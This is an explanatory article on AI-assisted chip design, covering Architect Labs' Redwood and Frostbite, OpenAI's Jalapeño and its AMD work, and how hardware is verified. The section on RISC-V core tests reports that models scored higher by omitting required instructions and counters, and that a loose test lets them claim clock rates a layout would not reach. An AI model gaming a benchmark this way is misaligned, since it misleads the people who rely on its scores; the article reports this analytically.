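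Architect Labs lists no equivalents of these parts in Redwood, which does little besides AI inference. Redwood can run a model without a host processor, but a robot would still need another chip to read its cameras, drive its motors and decide what to ask the model. A narrower chip should be more efficient at its one task, whether a human or an AI designs it. Much of the projected advantage may therefore come from specialisation, which the two human architects chose.

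Redwood is closer to one part of the Jetson's chip than to the whole module. Architect Labs also proposes using it as a block inside a larger chip, or as a separate die packaged with others. In either role, it would need no Arm cores or camera interfaces of its own, and a fair comparison would be with an accelerator block that a chip company can license.

The startup calls Redwood "production-worthy". The analyst Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, describes it as a prototype and a projection, which fits the evidence better. A working FPGA version shows that the logic is largely right, but a product also needs a layout, a manufactured chip, tests for factory defects and customer support. NVIDIA's Orin Nano has had all of these since 2023.

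### How interaction nets compute

Architect Labs gave its agents more freedom on Frostbite, letting them choose the architecture, instruction set and compiler as well as the circuits. They settled on a processor that runs programs as interaction nets, a model of computation that the computer scientist Yves Lafont published in 1990.

An interaction net is a graph of nodes joined by wires. Each node has several connection points, or ports, one of which is its principal port. As *Token-passing Optimal Reduction with Embedded Read-back* (2016) explains, two nodes form an active pair when a wire joins their principal ports. A rule then replaces the pair with a new piece of net. The computation ends when no active pairs remain.

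Addition is a simple example. Zero is a node called Z, and each S node in front of it adds one, so the number 2 is S–S–Z. An Add node's principal port connects to the first number, and its other two ports connect to the second number and the result.

| Active pair | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Add and S | An S goes into the result, and Add moves on to the rest of the first number |
| Add and Z | A wire connects the second number directly to the result |

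Adding 2 and 1 takes three rewrites. The first two move the S nodes of the number 2 into the result, and the third attaches the number 1 behind them, which gives S–S–S–Z. Practical systems do arithmetic with ordinary binary numbers and adders, but the rewriting works the same way.

A node has only one principal port, so it can belong to only one active pair at a time. Rewriting a pair changes only those two nodes and the wires attached to them. Rewrites therefore never conflict, so a machine can perform them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result.

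A conventional program makes this much harder, because any instruction may change a value that another one needs. Zen 6 and Arbel use register renaming, schedulers and load queues to find these dependencies during execution. In an interaction net, the wires already show them. Every value also has exactly one owner, so Frostbite doesn't need circuits to keep different cores' copies of shared data consistent.

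Interaction nets also require extra rewrites to copy and discard values. A program that needs a value twice must copy it with a special node, and it needs another kind of node to discard a value, whereas a conventional core simply reads the register again. The model is worthwhile only if the savings from parallelism and simpler hardware outweigh the extra work of copying.

### Five queens in 262 steps

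Architect Labs illustrates the parallelism with the puzzle of placing five queens on a five-by-five board so that none attacks another. An ordinary C++ program tries one position after another and backs up when it fails. The interaction net for the same search takes 3,183 rewrites, and the longest chain that must run in sequence is 262 rewrites. On average, about 12 rewrites (3,183 / 262) are ready at each step.

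A machine with unlimited hardware could finish in 262 steps. With four units that each perform one rewrite per step, the search needs at least 796 steps, a quarter of the 3,183 that one unit needs, and at most 992 if no unit is idle while work is waiting. Four units are between 3.2 and 4 times as fast as one. With twelve units, the range is wider, from 6.3 to 12 times, because the search starts with few choices and branches out later.

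These factors don't measure speed-up over a conventional processor, because a rewrite is not equivalent to an instruction. A row-by-row search for every solution tests 220 squares, so the net performs about 14 rewrites per square tested. A conventional core might need more or fewer than 14 instructions per square, depending on how the programmer stores the queens' positions.

A compiler for Vine, a language from the Cambridge startup Tendrils Compute, turns fairly ordinary-looking programs into interaction nets, so programmers don't have to draw these graphs by hand. The hope that interaction nets could run sequential programs in parallel is older than Vine. *An Implementation of Nested Pattern Matching in Interaction Nets* (2010) cited growing evidence that they could.

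Architect Labs says it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors", but its agents began by reading research papers and benchmarks. The literature they could draw on includes work on interaction nets and decades of research on machines that execute programs as graphs. In 1981, researchers at the University of Manchester had a working dataflow computer, which ran each operation as soon as its inputs arrived. The agents' contribution was to choose an unfashionable idea and develop it into a complete processor. The result still departs further from common designs than VerCore does.

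### A deleted specification and 37 changes

People at Architect Labs chose what Frostbite should be good at by selecting 25 test programs in five groups, based on how each program's work is arranged. The agents could use ten of the programs to tune the design, and the startup held back the other 15 until the final evaluation.

| Arrangement of the work | Programs for tuning | Programs held back | Example |
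|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent pieces | 3 | 3 | Matrix multiplication |
| Rounds of parallel work | 2 | 5 | Fourier transform |
| Long chains of steps | 2 | 2 | SHA-256 hashing |
| Branches that depend on data | 1 | 2 | Reading JSON files |
| Recursion | 2 | 3 | Placing queens |

The agents compared high-level ideas in simple Python models and wrote a 141-page document about the one they chose, covering the programming model, the runtime software and the main blocks of the chip. When the first RTL was ready, Architect Labs deleted the document because many of its numbers were far off. Some were physically impossible, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

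A weakness of designing in prose is that an agent can write a plausible estimate of a memory's size or a network's delay that no tool checks. The startup then made the description executable. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch*, it developed its own specification language, ASL, and used it for a model of the whole system, called Arcmodel.

Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip. Faisal reports that they tried 58 ideas and kept 37. Human architects also test ideas in simulators before they commit to RTL, but the agents could carry a successful idea through the compiler, the instruction set and the circuits without waiting for separate teams.

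The chip consists of small processing tiles. Four tiles and four nodes of level-3 cache form a block called a quad. A tile that runs out of work takes some from a busy neighbour, or powers down if no neighbour has any to spare. For example, if a sorting program splits its data in two and one half takes longer to sort, the tiles that finish early take over rewrites from the slower half instead of waiting. This is safe because the order of the rewrites doesn't affect the result.

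TechSpot reports that nobody had asked for this feature. It is a hardware version of work stealing, a technique parallel software has used since the 1990s. Moving work also means moving its data, so the chip saves energy only if the tiles don't exchange work too often.

### The factor of 4.59

Architect Labs reports that a quad achieves 4.59 times the performance per watt of a "modern, silicon-proven superscalar CPU". This is a geometric mean, which multiplies the 25 individual ratios and takes the 25th root. The ten tuned programs averaged 6.02 and the 15 unseen ones 3.83. The published figures are consistent with each other:

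6.02^(10/25) × 3.83^(15/25) = 4.59

The 3.83 figure is the better guide to how Frostbite would perform on a new program, and Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, put it directly below the headline. A likely cause of the drop is that the agents picked changes that helped the ten programs they could see. The mix of programs probably isn't the cause, because about half of each set consists of independent pieces or rounds of parallel work, the two groups that suit Frostbite best. Holding back 15 programs was good practice because it revealed the drop. But the startup chose those programs too, from the same five groups, so even 3.83 may be too high for other kinds of software.

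Architect Labs won't name the rival core, citing legal reasons. This may be because licences for commercial cores often restrict publishing test results. Faisal describes it as an in-order core that can start two instructions per cycle, so "superscalar" is correct, but the core is far simpler than Zen 6 or Arbel. TechSpot compares it to the small cores that handle background tasks in phones.

Comparing Frostbite with a small core is reasonable because the claim is about efficiency, though it would make a claim about speed less impressive. Phones contain small cores because they use less energy per instruction than large out-of-order ones. The result doesn't show that Frostbite could replace a server core, because customers also pay for the speed of each thread.

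Faisal also reports that a quad covers 0.792 square millimetres, compared with 0.895 for the rival, and has 8.77 times the rival's performance per area. If this ratio and the power-efficiency ratio come from the same tests, the quad is about 7.8 times as fast as the rival and uses about 1.7 times as much power. Each of the quad's four tiles would then be about twice as fast as the rival core.

Faisal doesn't say whether Frostbite's performance figures use the 800 MHz clock rate the design reached at synthesis or the 500 MHz it reached in the final layout. If they use 800 MHz, the performance-per-area advantage at 500 MHz would fall from 8.77 to about 5.5. Performance per watt would change less, because a slower clock also reduces power.

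The test programs are also very small. Three of them follow SPLASH-2, a 1990s benchmark suite for parallel computers, but with problems 64 times smaller. Architect Labs says the normal sizes are unsuitable for exploratory work, presumably because simulating them takes too long. SPLASH-2's standard Fourier transform works on about 1 MB of data. A 64th of that is 16 KB, which fits in the first-level cache of an ordinary phone core, so the test barely uses main memory.

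Problem size matters more for Frostbite than for a conventional core, because Frostbite's efficiency depends partly on keeping data in small memories next to the tiles. With larger problems, data would travel further and the tiles would wait for it more often. The rival would slow down too, so the ratio could move either way.

The startup calculated Frostbite's power with models because the chip hasn't been made. It says matching these figures to real silicon would take several rounds of manufacture. An error of 20 or 30% would not erase a 3.83-fold lead. A larger risk is that the comparison omits something a working system needs, such as connections to external memory.

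The comparison also covers software. Existing x86 or Arm programs don't run on Frostbite, so somebody had to write the tests in Vine or translate them. The agents improved Frostbite's compiler together with the chip, whereas the rival used its makers' general-purpose tools. Some of the gain may therefore come from better compiled code, which customers would not get automatically for their own software.

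### Beyond a small in-order core

Unlike VerCore, Redwood and Frostbite each combine many units that must exchange data, and each needed new software. Redwood also handles real external memory, while Frostbite has caches and a new instruction set. These features distinguish a chip from a core, and earlier AI-made designs had few of them.

Going by its published area, a Frostbite quad is roughly 160 times as large as the square that contains VerCore's layout. Four identical tiles make up much of the quad, so the distinct logic is at most about a quarter of it. A quarter of the quad has room for 3.4 million gates the size of ASAP7's smallest NAND gate, some 70 times VerCore's 48,000 gate equivalents. The true figure is probably much lower, because memory takes up part of the area. Even 3.4 million is only a fortieth of the upper limit estimated earlier for the logic of one Zen 6c core.

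| | VerCore | Redwood | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture chosen by | People | People | Agents |
| Instruction set | RISC-V | Own accelerator design | New |
| Highest reported clock rate | 1.48 GHz in layout | 250 MHz on an FPGA | 500 MHz in layout |
| Process for the main figures | Predictive 7 nm (ASAP7) | Samsung 8 nm, projected | 7 nm |
| Furthest stage of proof | Layout | FPGA | Layout |

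Redwood runs real AI models on an FPGA, but its 8 nm figures are projections, and Architect Labs has not announced a finished layout for that process. Frostbite has a layout, but its performance figures come from models of the chip. Faisal gives its process only as 7 nm and doesn't say whether it is one a factory offers or a predictive one like ASAP7.

Neither TechSpot nor Faisal mentions an operating system for Frostbite, although Architect Labs calls it a general-purpose CPU. The startup next plans to put Frostbite on an FPGA and let anyone run programs on it. Outsiders could then try software the startup did not select, including programs too large to simulate quickly.

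## Jalapeño, a production chip designed by engineers with AI models

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a full-scale accelerator for running language models in data centres. Engineers led its design and gave AI models part of the work. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip in June with Broadcom, which helps customers turn their designs into finished chips. By then, engineering samples were already running language models in the lab at the intended clock rate and power. None of the designs from Verkor or Architect Labs has reached that stage. It is harder to establish how much of Jalapeño's success is due to AI.

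### A data-centre chip with 64 slices

Jalapeño is a commercial-scale chip by the usual measures. TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Tom's Hardware describes the die as reticle-sized, like each of the two dies in Blackwell, and counts six stacks of high-bandwidth memory around it.

OpenAI presented the chip's architecture in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processors. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* lists a clock rate of 1.70 GHz and up to 13.4 petaflops, or 13.4 quadrillion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers. The chip has 216 GB of memory, which is 232 billion bytes because memory is counted in powers of two. The memory supplies up to 15.4 terabytes per second, nearly twice as much as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 and about 70% of the estimate for Rubin.

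Each of the chip's 64 core slices has its own slice of the memory, with about 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Because the slices repeat the same logic, Jalapeño, like other accelerators, has much less distinct logic than total logic. Repetition also makes small improvements more valuable. If an engineer or an AI model removes a tenth of the gates from a circuit in every slice, the chip saves that area 64 times.

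### Faster per watt, not always per chip

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with NVIDIA's Blackwell systems on three openly available language models. OpenAI used InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that measures the whole process of answering a request. It divided each system's throughput by the rated power of its accelerators, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

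Multiplying throughput per kilowatt by the same power ratings gives throughput per chip. On Kimi K2.5, for example, Jalapeño processes 18,195 tokens per second per kilowatt, or about 12,700 per chip. The GB300 processes 11,862 per kilowatt but 16,600 per chip.

| Model and NVIDIA system | Peak throughput per watt, Jalapeño / NVIDIA | Peak throughput per chip, Jalapeño / NVIDIA | Shortest time per request, Jalapeño and NVIDIA |
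|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.03 s and 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1, GB300 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.65 s and 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5, GB300 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.56 s and 5.31 s |

On the two larger models, one GB300 does more work than one Jalapeño at peak throughput. OpenAI argues that performance per unit of power is the more useful standard. That is reasonable for a company whose data centres have a limited power supply, but a buyer who pays per chip might prefer to compare performance per chip.

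Some of OpenAI's other ratios are much larger but less informative. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño has 104 times the GB300's throughput per kilowatt at the GB300's fastest setting for a single DeepSeek R1 user. At that setting, the GB300 serves very few users at once, so its throughput is close to its minimum, while Jalapeño is still far from its own limit.

These results were measured on real silicon and have some outside support. SemiAnalysis ran the benchmark with OpenAI's engineers in OpenAI's lab, and according to Jon Peddie Research, Jalapeño delivered more throughput per watt than chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Google in nearly every scenario. But NVIDIA's Blackwell is an older generation, made on a 4 nm process with slower memory. For each kilowatt of rated power, Jalapeño can read 22 terabytes per second from memory, while the Blackwell-based GB300 can read less than 6. Tom's Hardware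 pointed out in June that it was still unclear how Jalapeño would compare with Rubin and AMD's MI400 series.

In August OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production and planned to start deploying it in its own data centres by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that deployment would be limited in 2026 and grow in 2027, and that OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models.

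### Nine months, or sixteen

OpenAI took nine months to get from initial design to tapeout, counting from the first RTL code, and believes no high-performance chip of this kind has been developed faster. SemiAnalysis dates the start of design work to mid-2024, and Jon Peddie Research puts tapeout roughly 16 months after the start. Getting from concept to first silicon took just under 20 months.

The longer counts are the fair comparison with the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give for a leading-edge chip, because development includes choosing an architecture. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years as the usual design time for a custom chip. By that standard Jalapeño was fast, especially for a company's first chip, but it was not two to four times as fast as usual, as the nine-month figure suggests. A bullet point in OpenAI's June announcement goes further and claims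 nine months "from design to production", but production qualification was still under way in August.

The team was also small, averaging fewer than 100 people at OpenAI over 20 months, or at most about 165 person-years. The rough upper limit for NextSilicon, which designed several chips and a compiler over eight years, was 1,200 person-years. However, OpenAI's headcount excludes its partners. Broadcom took over once the design was a list of gates and did the physical design. It also supplied the networking technology, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards and racks.

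OpenAI credits part of the speed to its models, which helped engineers explore alternative implementations and shortened the cycle of changing a design, measuring it and verifying it again. Another reason, according to Tom's Hardware, is that Broadcom could reuse logic from earlier chips. SemiAnalysis thinks AI did speed up the work, but also mentions heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison, so we don't know how much each cause contributed. The models can't have been the only cause, since a company with no experienced partner would have had to do the physical design itself or buy it.

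### Smaller adders and multipliers

AI's effect on the circuits is easier to measure than its effect on the schedule. OpenAI described the circuit changes in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's report on the post, the team began using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025, and even that model found savings that the conventional design flow had missed.

Most of the changes were to arithmetic circuits. In the vector unit, the models reworked floating-point adders and multipliers and the logic that converts numbers between formats, and changed how work is divided into pipeline stages. In the matrix unit, they redesigned floating-point circuits and the circuits for low-precision dot products, which multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results.

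One rewritten multiplier takes up about 15% less cell area and delivers its result after one clock cycle instead of two. Both gains can come from the same change, because a one-cycle multiplier doesn't need the flip-flops that a two-cycle multiplier uses to store its intermediate result between cycles. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, that intermediate result might be two 48-bit rows that still have to be added. Storing them takes 96 flip-flops, or about 480 gate equivalents at five per flip-flop.

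A one-cycle multiplier needs no such storage, but at 1.70 GHz it must finish the whole calculation in 588 picoseconds. The larger gates needed to meet that limit would cancel some of the saving, so a circuit that is both smaller and a cycle shorter probably has a better arrangement of its logic. Synthesis software is good at simplifying the logic between two sets of registers, but it generally keeps the RTL's method of calculation, whereas the models could change it.

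A rewritten adder also saved about 15%, with its latency unchanged at two cycles. OpenAI estimates total savings of about 13% of the cell area in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the improvements while testing the first chips. Those tests can show that the new circuits work, but the size of the savings is still an estimate because nobody manufactured the versions used for comparison.

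The savings explain little of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell. If a matrix unit shrinks by 10%, about 11% more units fit in the same area. Even if OpenAI had used all the saved area for more units, peak arithmetic performance would have risen by about 11%, whereas the lead in throughput per watt is 50 to 90%. The real effect is probably smaller, because memory bandwidth is the main limit while a model generates its answer and cell area doesn't include the chip's memory arrays. Most of the lead must come from the process, memory and architecture, all of which people chose.

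Still, 10% is a lot for circuits such as adders and multipliers, which engineers have optimised since the 1950s. The savings came on a tight schedule and, according to OpenAI, let the team fit more computing power into the chip without delaying it.

The models also wrote software for the finished chip. Using a newer model and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the company's team got three language models that were not in the original plan running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as kernels written by human experts. This gain is larger than any from the circuits, though OpenAI notes that it doesn't apply to the whole model. SemiAnalysis also saw the chip run the 1993 video game Doom, which OpenAI had ported using only prompts to Codex.

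### How engineers prove that a rewrite is equivalent

A model that rewrites a multiplier can easily break it. OpenAI's models use design software from Synopsys to check that a changed circuit still does what the original did, and to compare their power, performance and area.

Engineers can check this kind of change with **equivalence checking**, which is much stronger than testing. The software connects both versions of the circuit to the same inputs and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its two inputs differ. A solver then looks for any combination of inputs that makes one of these gates output 1. If it finds one, the engineer has an example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the two versions produce the same outputs for every possible input.

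For example, a circuit that computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) needs three gates. Rewriting it as a AND (b OR c) gives the same output with two gates.

| a | b | c | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real arithmetic circuits have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 585 years. Solvers instead reason about the structure of the two circuits. For example, they may prove that a signal inside one always equals a signal inside the other, then use that result in the rest of the proof. Multipliers are especially hard for solvers because two designs can reach the same product through different intermediate values. For these circuits, engineers split the proof into smaller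 steps or use solvers made for arithmetic.

Changing the latency complicates the proof. If the original multiplier takes two cycles and the new one takes one, their outputs differ in almost every cycle even though both are correct. The software must instead prove that the new circuit's output in each cycle equals the original's output one cycle later. The circuits around the multiplier also have to read the result earlier, so they need a separate check.

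Another difficulty is that floating-point results depend on the order of addition. Suppose a circuit keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. A dot-product circuit that adds in a new order would therefore fail a strict equivalence check, even if its answers were more accurate. Engineers would have to decide which differences to accept and prove that the circuit produces no others.

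Rewriting proven circuits is an unusually good task for AI because equivalence-checking software can compare each new version with the original. A model can try hundreds of unorthodox versions, and the software rejects every one that computes something different. The original serves as a complete specification, so a rewrite that passes may keep old bugs but adds no new ones. The designer of a new processor, human or AI, has no such original to compare with. This may be a large part of why AI-written logic first reached commercial silicon as better adders and multipliers.

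### AMD's processors

OpenAI has since applied the same approach to AMD's chips. Its models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship graphics processor, improving power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD confirmed improvements of less than 10% on blocks of its next flagship CPU.

凤凰网 reports that AMD put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its production design files for later versions. This is the strongest evidence so far that a commercial chip company trusts logic written by AI. AMD's engineers had already optimised the blocks heavily, and a fault in a flagship product would cost the company far more than it would gain from saving a few per cent of area.

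The results also counter the objection raised against VerCore, that the models had seen similar designs in their training data. AMD doesn't publish the code of its graphics processors, so the models cannot have copied a better version of AMD's own blocks, though they may have learned general techniques from public circuits.

The 14% figure is a maximum, so other blocks gained less. It is also a combined measure, so it could mean a circuit that is smaller, faster or uses less power. It applies to single blocks, so if a block takes up 5% of a chip and becomes 14% smaller, the chip shrinks by 0.7%. 凤凰网 itself warns against expecting the same percentage for a whole GPU or CPU.

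OpenAI adds that the work achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year. The one-year figure is necessarily a guess at how long the same engineers would have needed without the models, and OpenAI sells those models.

雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* goes much further and opens by saying that large models have officially taken over microarchitecture design. The results don't support this. AMD's architects had already settled the purpose, interfaces and place in the chip of the blocks the models improved, and AMD remained responsible for making the blocks work together.

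### Two tests on small RISC-V cores

The successes OpenAI reported on Jalapeño and AMD's chips came from projects it chose. Its November post also includes a more systematic test, with 9,881 scored runs on two open-source 32-bit RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex.

The two cores are very different starting points. PicoRV32 is designed to be small and run at a high clock rate. It has no pipeline and averages about four clock cycles per instruction. Ibex, which the non-profit lowRISC maintains, has a short pipeline and is the processor in OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips. Both are about as simple as VerCore or simpler.

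OpenAI gave its models two kinds of task. In one, they received the existing RTL and had to raise the core's throughput. In the other, they had to write a processor's RTL from written requirements alone.

| | Improving the existing core | Designing a core from a specification |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The RTL of PicoRV32 or Ibex | Requirements in words |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on PicoRV32 | Highest average of the models, about twice GPT-6 Astra's | Average score above 0.7 |
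| GPT-6.2 Astra on Ibex | Highest average of the models | Average score of about 0.75 |
| All five models | Lower scores | Higher scores on both cores |

Raising throughput involves the same trade-off between clock rate and cycles per instruction as VerCore's branches did. Suppose a core runs at 500 MHz and needs four cycles per instruction, so it completes 125 million instructions per second. A model then changes the design to fetch each instruction while the previous one executes. This cuts the average to two cycles per instruction but adds logic to the slowest path, which lowers the clock rate to 400 MHz. The core now completes 200 million instructions per second, 60% more. If the clock rate had fallen to 250 MHz, throughput would not have changed.

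GPT-6.2 Astra achieved its lead in runs with a comparable budget of about 112,000 tokens each, far less than the tens of billions that Verkor used for VerCore. The budget may be close to what Hsu's agent used, because only about 2% of Hsu's 25 million tokens were new text, or roughly 125,000 for each of the four runs. The score doubled between two closely related models at the same budget, which is a sign of rapid progress, at least on this task.

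The large number of runs is a strength because their averages show how a model typically performs. Verkor and Hsu each drew their main conclusions from single runs, which could have been lucky. If OpenAI had divided its runs evenly among five models, two tasks and two cores, each combination would have had almost 500, spread over several token budgets.

Surprisingly, all five models scored higher when they had to design a whole core than when they had to improve an existing one. One likely reason is that PicoRV32's code assumes that the core works on one instruction at a time. To add a pipeline, a model has to rework most of that code without breaking anything, while a model that starts from a specification can plan for a pipeline from the beginning.

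Another reason, according to OpenAI, is that a model writing a new core could leave out parts of the original, such as some additional instructions and the performance counters, which record how often certain events occur. Less logic usually means shorter paths and a higher clock rate, so a less complete core could score better even though a customer who needs the missing instructions would not accept it.

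The training-data objection applies fully here too. PicoRV32 and Ibex are among the best-known open-source cores, and the models have probably seen the code for both, as well as many faster designs for the same instruction set. This has little effect on the comparison between models if they all saw similar data. But it makes a score of 0.75 on Ibex weak evidence of how well a model would design a processor unlike any public one.

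OpenAI wants future versions of the test to include stricter requirements for functions, a limit on chip area, and timing checks after physical synthesis, which estimates where the gates will sit and how long the wires between them will be. Without an area limit, a model can make a core faster by adding gates that users of a small core would not want to pay for. A model can also earn points for a clock rate that the core would not reach in a layout, because the test does not check timing at that later stage. VerCore and Hsu's core went through that stage, so the two smaller projects had the more demanding test in this respect.

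The company is now working with Synopsys on a model called GPT-Synopsys, which is meant to operate chip-design software as a professional engineer does.

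## Verification

Checking every pair of inputs to a 32-bit multiplier would take a fast computer centuries. A multiplier is still one of the simpler parts of a processor to check, because its output depends only on its two inputs. Most circuits also have memory, so their output depends on what they have stored as well. Hsu's five-stage RISC-V core has 1,607 flip-flops, so in principle it has 2^1607 possible states, a number with 484 digits. The core can't reach most of these states, but working out which ones it can reach is a hard problem.

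Connecting units makes verification even harder. Suppose a core has six units, each with ten situations worth testing. A queue of loads, for example, might be empty, full, or holding a load whose address matches an earlier store. Testing the units separately takes 60 tests, but testing every combination takes a million. Adding a seventh unit of similar size increases the code by a sixth but the number of combinations tenfold.

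Engineers limit this growth by letting units interact only through narrow, well-defined interfaces, so most combinations don't need their own test. They can do less of this in fast processors. In an out-of-order core, one mispredicted branch affects the schedulers, the register names, the load and store queues and the reorder buffer at the same time.

### What each method can miss

In a directed test, an engineer sets up a particular situation in simulation, such as a full queue, and checks what happens. Directed tests miss whatever the engineer didn't think of. Random tests can find some of those cases, but they rarely generate values that match. Two random 32-bit addresses match about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so purely random tests would almost never check a load that reads the address of an unfinished store. Engineers therefore constrain the generator, for example to 16 addresses,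 so that one pair in 16 matches.

Other bugs appear only when the inputs meet certain constraints. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that an AI agent wrote for a network filter, which has to compare whole addresses. A faulty version that compares only the lower 16 bits gives a wrong answer only if two addresses have the same lower 16 bits but different upper bits. The tests included no such pair. Among 16 addresses chosen at random, the chance that any two form such a pair is about 0.2%.

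Both kinds of test need a way to tell whether a result is right. Engineers often compare the circuit with a reference model, a program that computes what the circuit should do. This comparison misses any mistake the two share. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong reference model can let a test pass even though the check is flawed. A model that computes only results also won't reveal that a circuit is far too slow or leaks secret data through its cache.

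Even complete coverage doesn't show that a design is correct. For example, suppose a small circuit has two 8-bit inputs, a and b, and an enable signal. It should output a + b when enable is 1, and 0 otherwise, but the designer has typed OR instead of plus.

| Test | Enable | a | b | Correct output | Output with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 01010101 (85) | 10101010 (170) | 255 | 255 |
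| 2 | 0 | 10101010 (170) | 01010101 (85) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 01010101 (85) | 10101010 (170) | 255 | 255 |

These three tests execute every line, take both branches, and change every input and output bit from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Coverage is therefore 100% for lines, conditions, branches and bit changes. The circuit passes, but it outputs 1 for 1 + 1. OR and addition give the same result whenever the two numbers have no 1 in the same position, as in all three tests. A single random pair of numbers would have had a 90% chance of exposing this bug. Engineers can also list situations that the tests must reach, such as an addition with a carry, but that helps only if somebody thinks of the right one.

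For a formal proof, an engineer writes a property, such as "the queue never accepts an entry when it is full", and a tool called a model checker tries to prove it. If the property can fail, the tool produces a sequence of inputs that makes it fail. *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (Tran, 2026) uses a common technique called k-induction. The tool first proves that the property holds for k cycles after a reset. It then proves that any k correct cycles in a row are followed by another, which extends the proof to all later cycles.

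A formal proof covers only the properties someone specified. A queue proven never to overflow may still return its entries in the wrong order. A proof can also depend on a false assumption about the inputs. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial et al., 2026) reports that the number of states limits how large a design formal tools can handle, so formal proof works best on individual blocks.

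Emulators are special-purpose machines that run RTL much faster than software simulators, so they can test a whole chip with real programs. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 cycles of a large chip per second and an emulator runs 1 million. An operating system that needs 2 billion cycles to start would take 23 days on the simulator and 33 minutes on the emulator. But an emulated chip runs far below its intended clock rate, so emulation can't reveal signals that arrive too late at full speed.

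Manufactured chips are faster still. A chip running at 4 GHz completes as many cycles in one second as the simulator does in 46 days. However, engineers can observe only a few of the signals inside a finished chip, so they may need weeks to trace a fault that appears once an hour. Fixing the fault often means manufacturing the chip again.

Even all these methods together don't guarantee a working product. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail when firmware, power management and real workloads are combined, even though their blocks are correct, their proofs pass and their software starts in emulation.

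### How often bugs reach silicon

First-silicon success fell to 5% in the latest Siemens survey, continuing a longer decline. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30% and a rate of 24% in the survey before the 2024 one.

Part of that decline may come from a change in who answered. Until 2022 the organisers recruited participants from industry lists, and since 2024 they have used a sample provider. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore warns against comparing exact values across the change. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable because both surveys recruited in the same way. However, only 320 participants in the 2026 survey worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens also had an especially large number of participants from processor and AI accelerator projects,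 which are harder than average, and it sells verification software. The figure has still clearly fallen, and processors and accelerators matter most for the comparison with AI-made designs.

Logic errors remain a major reason that chips need a second round of manufacture, but Siemens also lists firmware, security, power, clocking and timing as causes. A second round therefore doesn't always mean that functional verification missed something.

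Companies have these problems even though they spend more labour on verifying designs than on writing them. Zheng and colleagues cite the 2024 survey, in which the average custom-chip project had more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 design engineers at its peak. The designers spent about half their time on verification, so it took up roughly three quarters of the labour, or about 20 of 26 engineers. SemiWiki reports about five verification engineers per designer for processors, with debugging taking 47% of verification time.

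Some bugs reach customers despite all this work. Manufacturers publish them in lists called errata. Intel's list for its sixth-generation Core processors, which went on sale in 2015, has at least 150 entries. Number 150 concerns loops of fewer than 64 instructions that use both one byte of a register, such as AH, and the wider register that contains it. If both threads of the core are active, such a loop can cause unpredictable behaviour under rare internal conditions. Developers of the OCaml programming language came across the bug while investigating unexplained crashes.

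The fault occurs only when a particular kind of loop, a second busy thread and a rare internal state coincide, so tests of individual units would have been unlikely to find it. Intel corrected it with a microcode update. Most small cores have no microcode, so their makers would have to work around such a bug in software or manufacture a new version.

### Why small RISC-V cores are an easy case

Anyone designing a RISC-V core can use a published specification, ready-made test programs and the Spike simulator, which many other engineers have already used. Verkor's agent could check its core against Spike, so it didn't have to work out for itself what each program should do.

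A short pipeline also limits the number of instruction sequences to test. A five-stage core has at most five instructions in progress at once. If an engineer sorts instructions into ten kinds, five instructions can form 100,000 sequences, and a simulator can run them all. Different registers and data values add many more cases, but the core treats most of them alike. Arbel can have 480 unfinished instructions, which allows 10^480 sequences of the same ten kinds.

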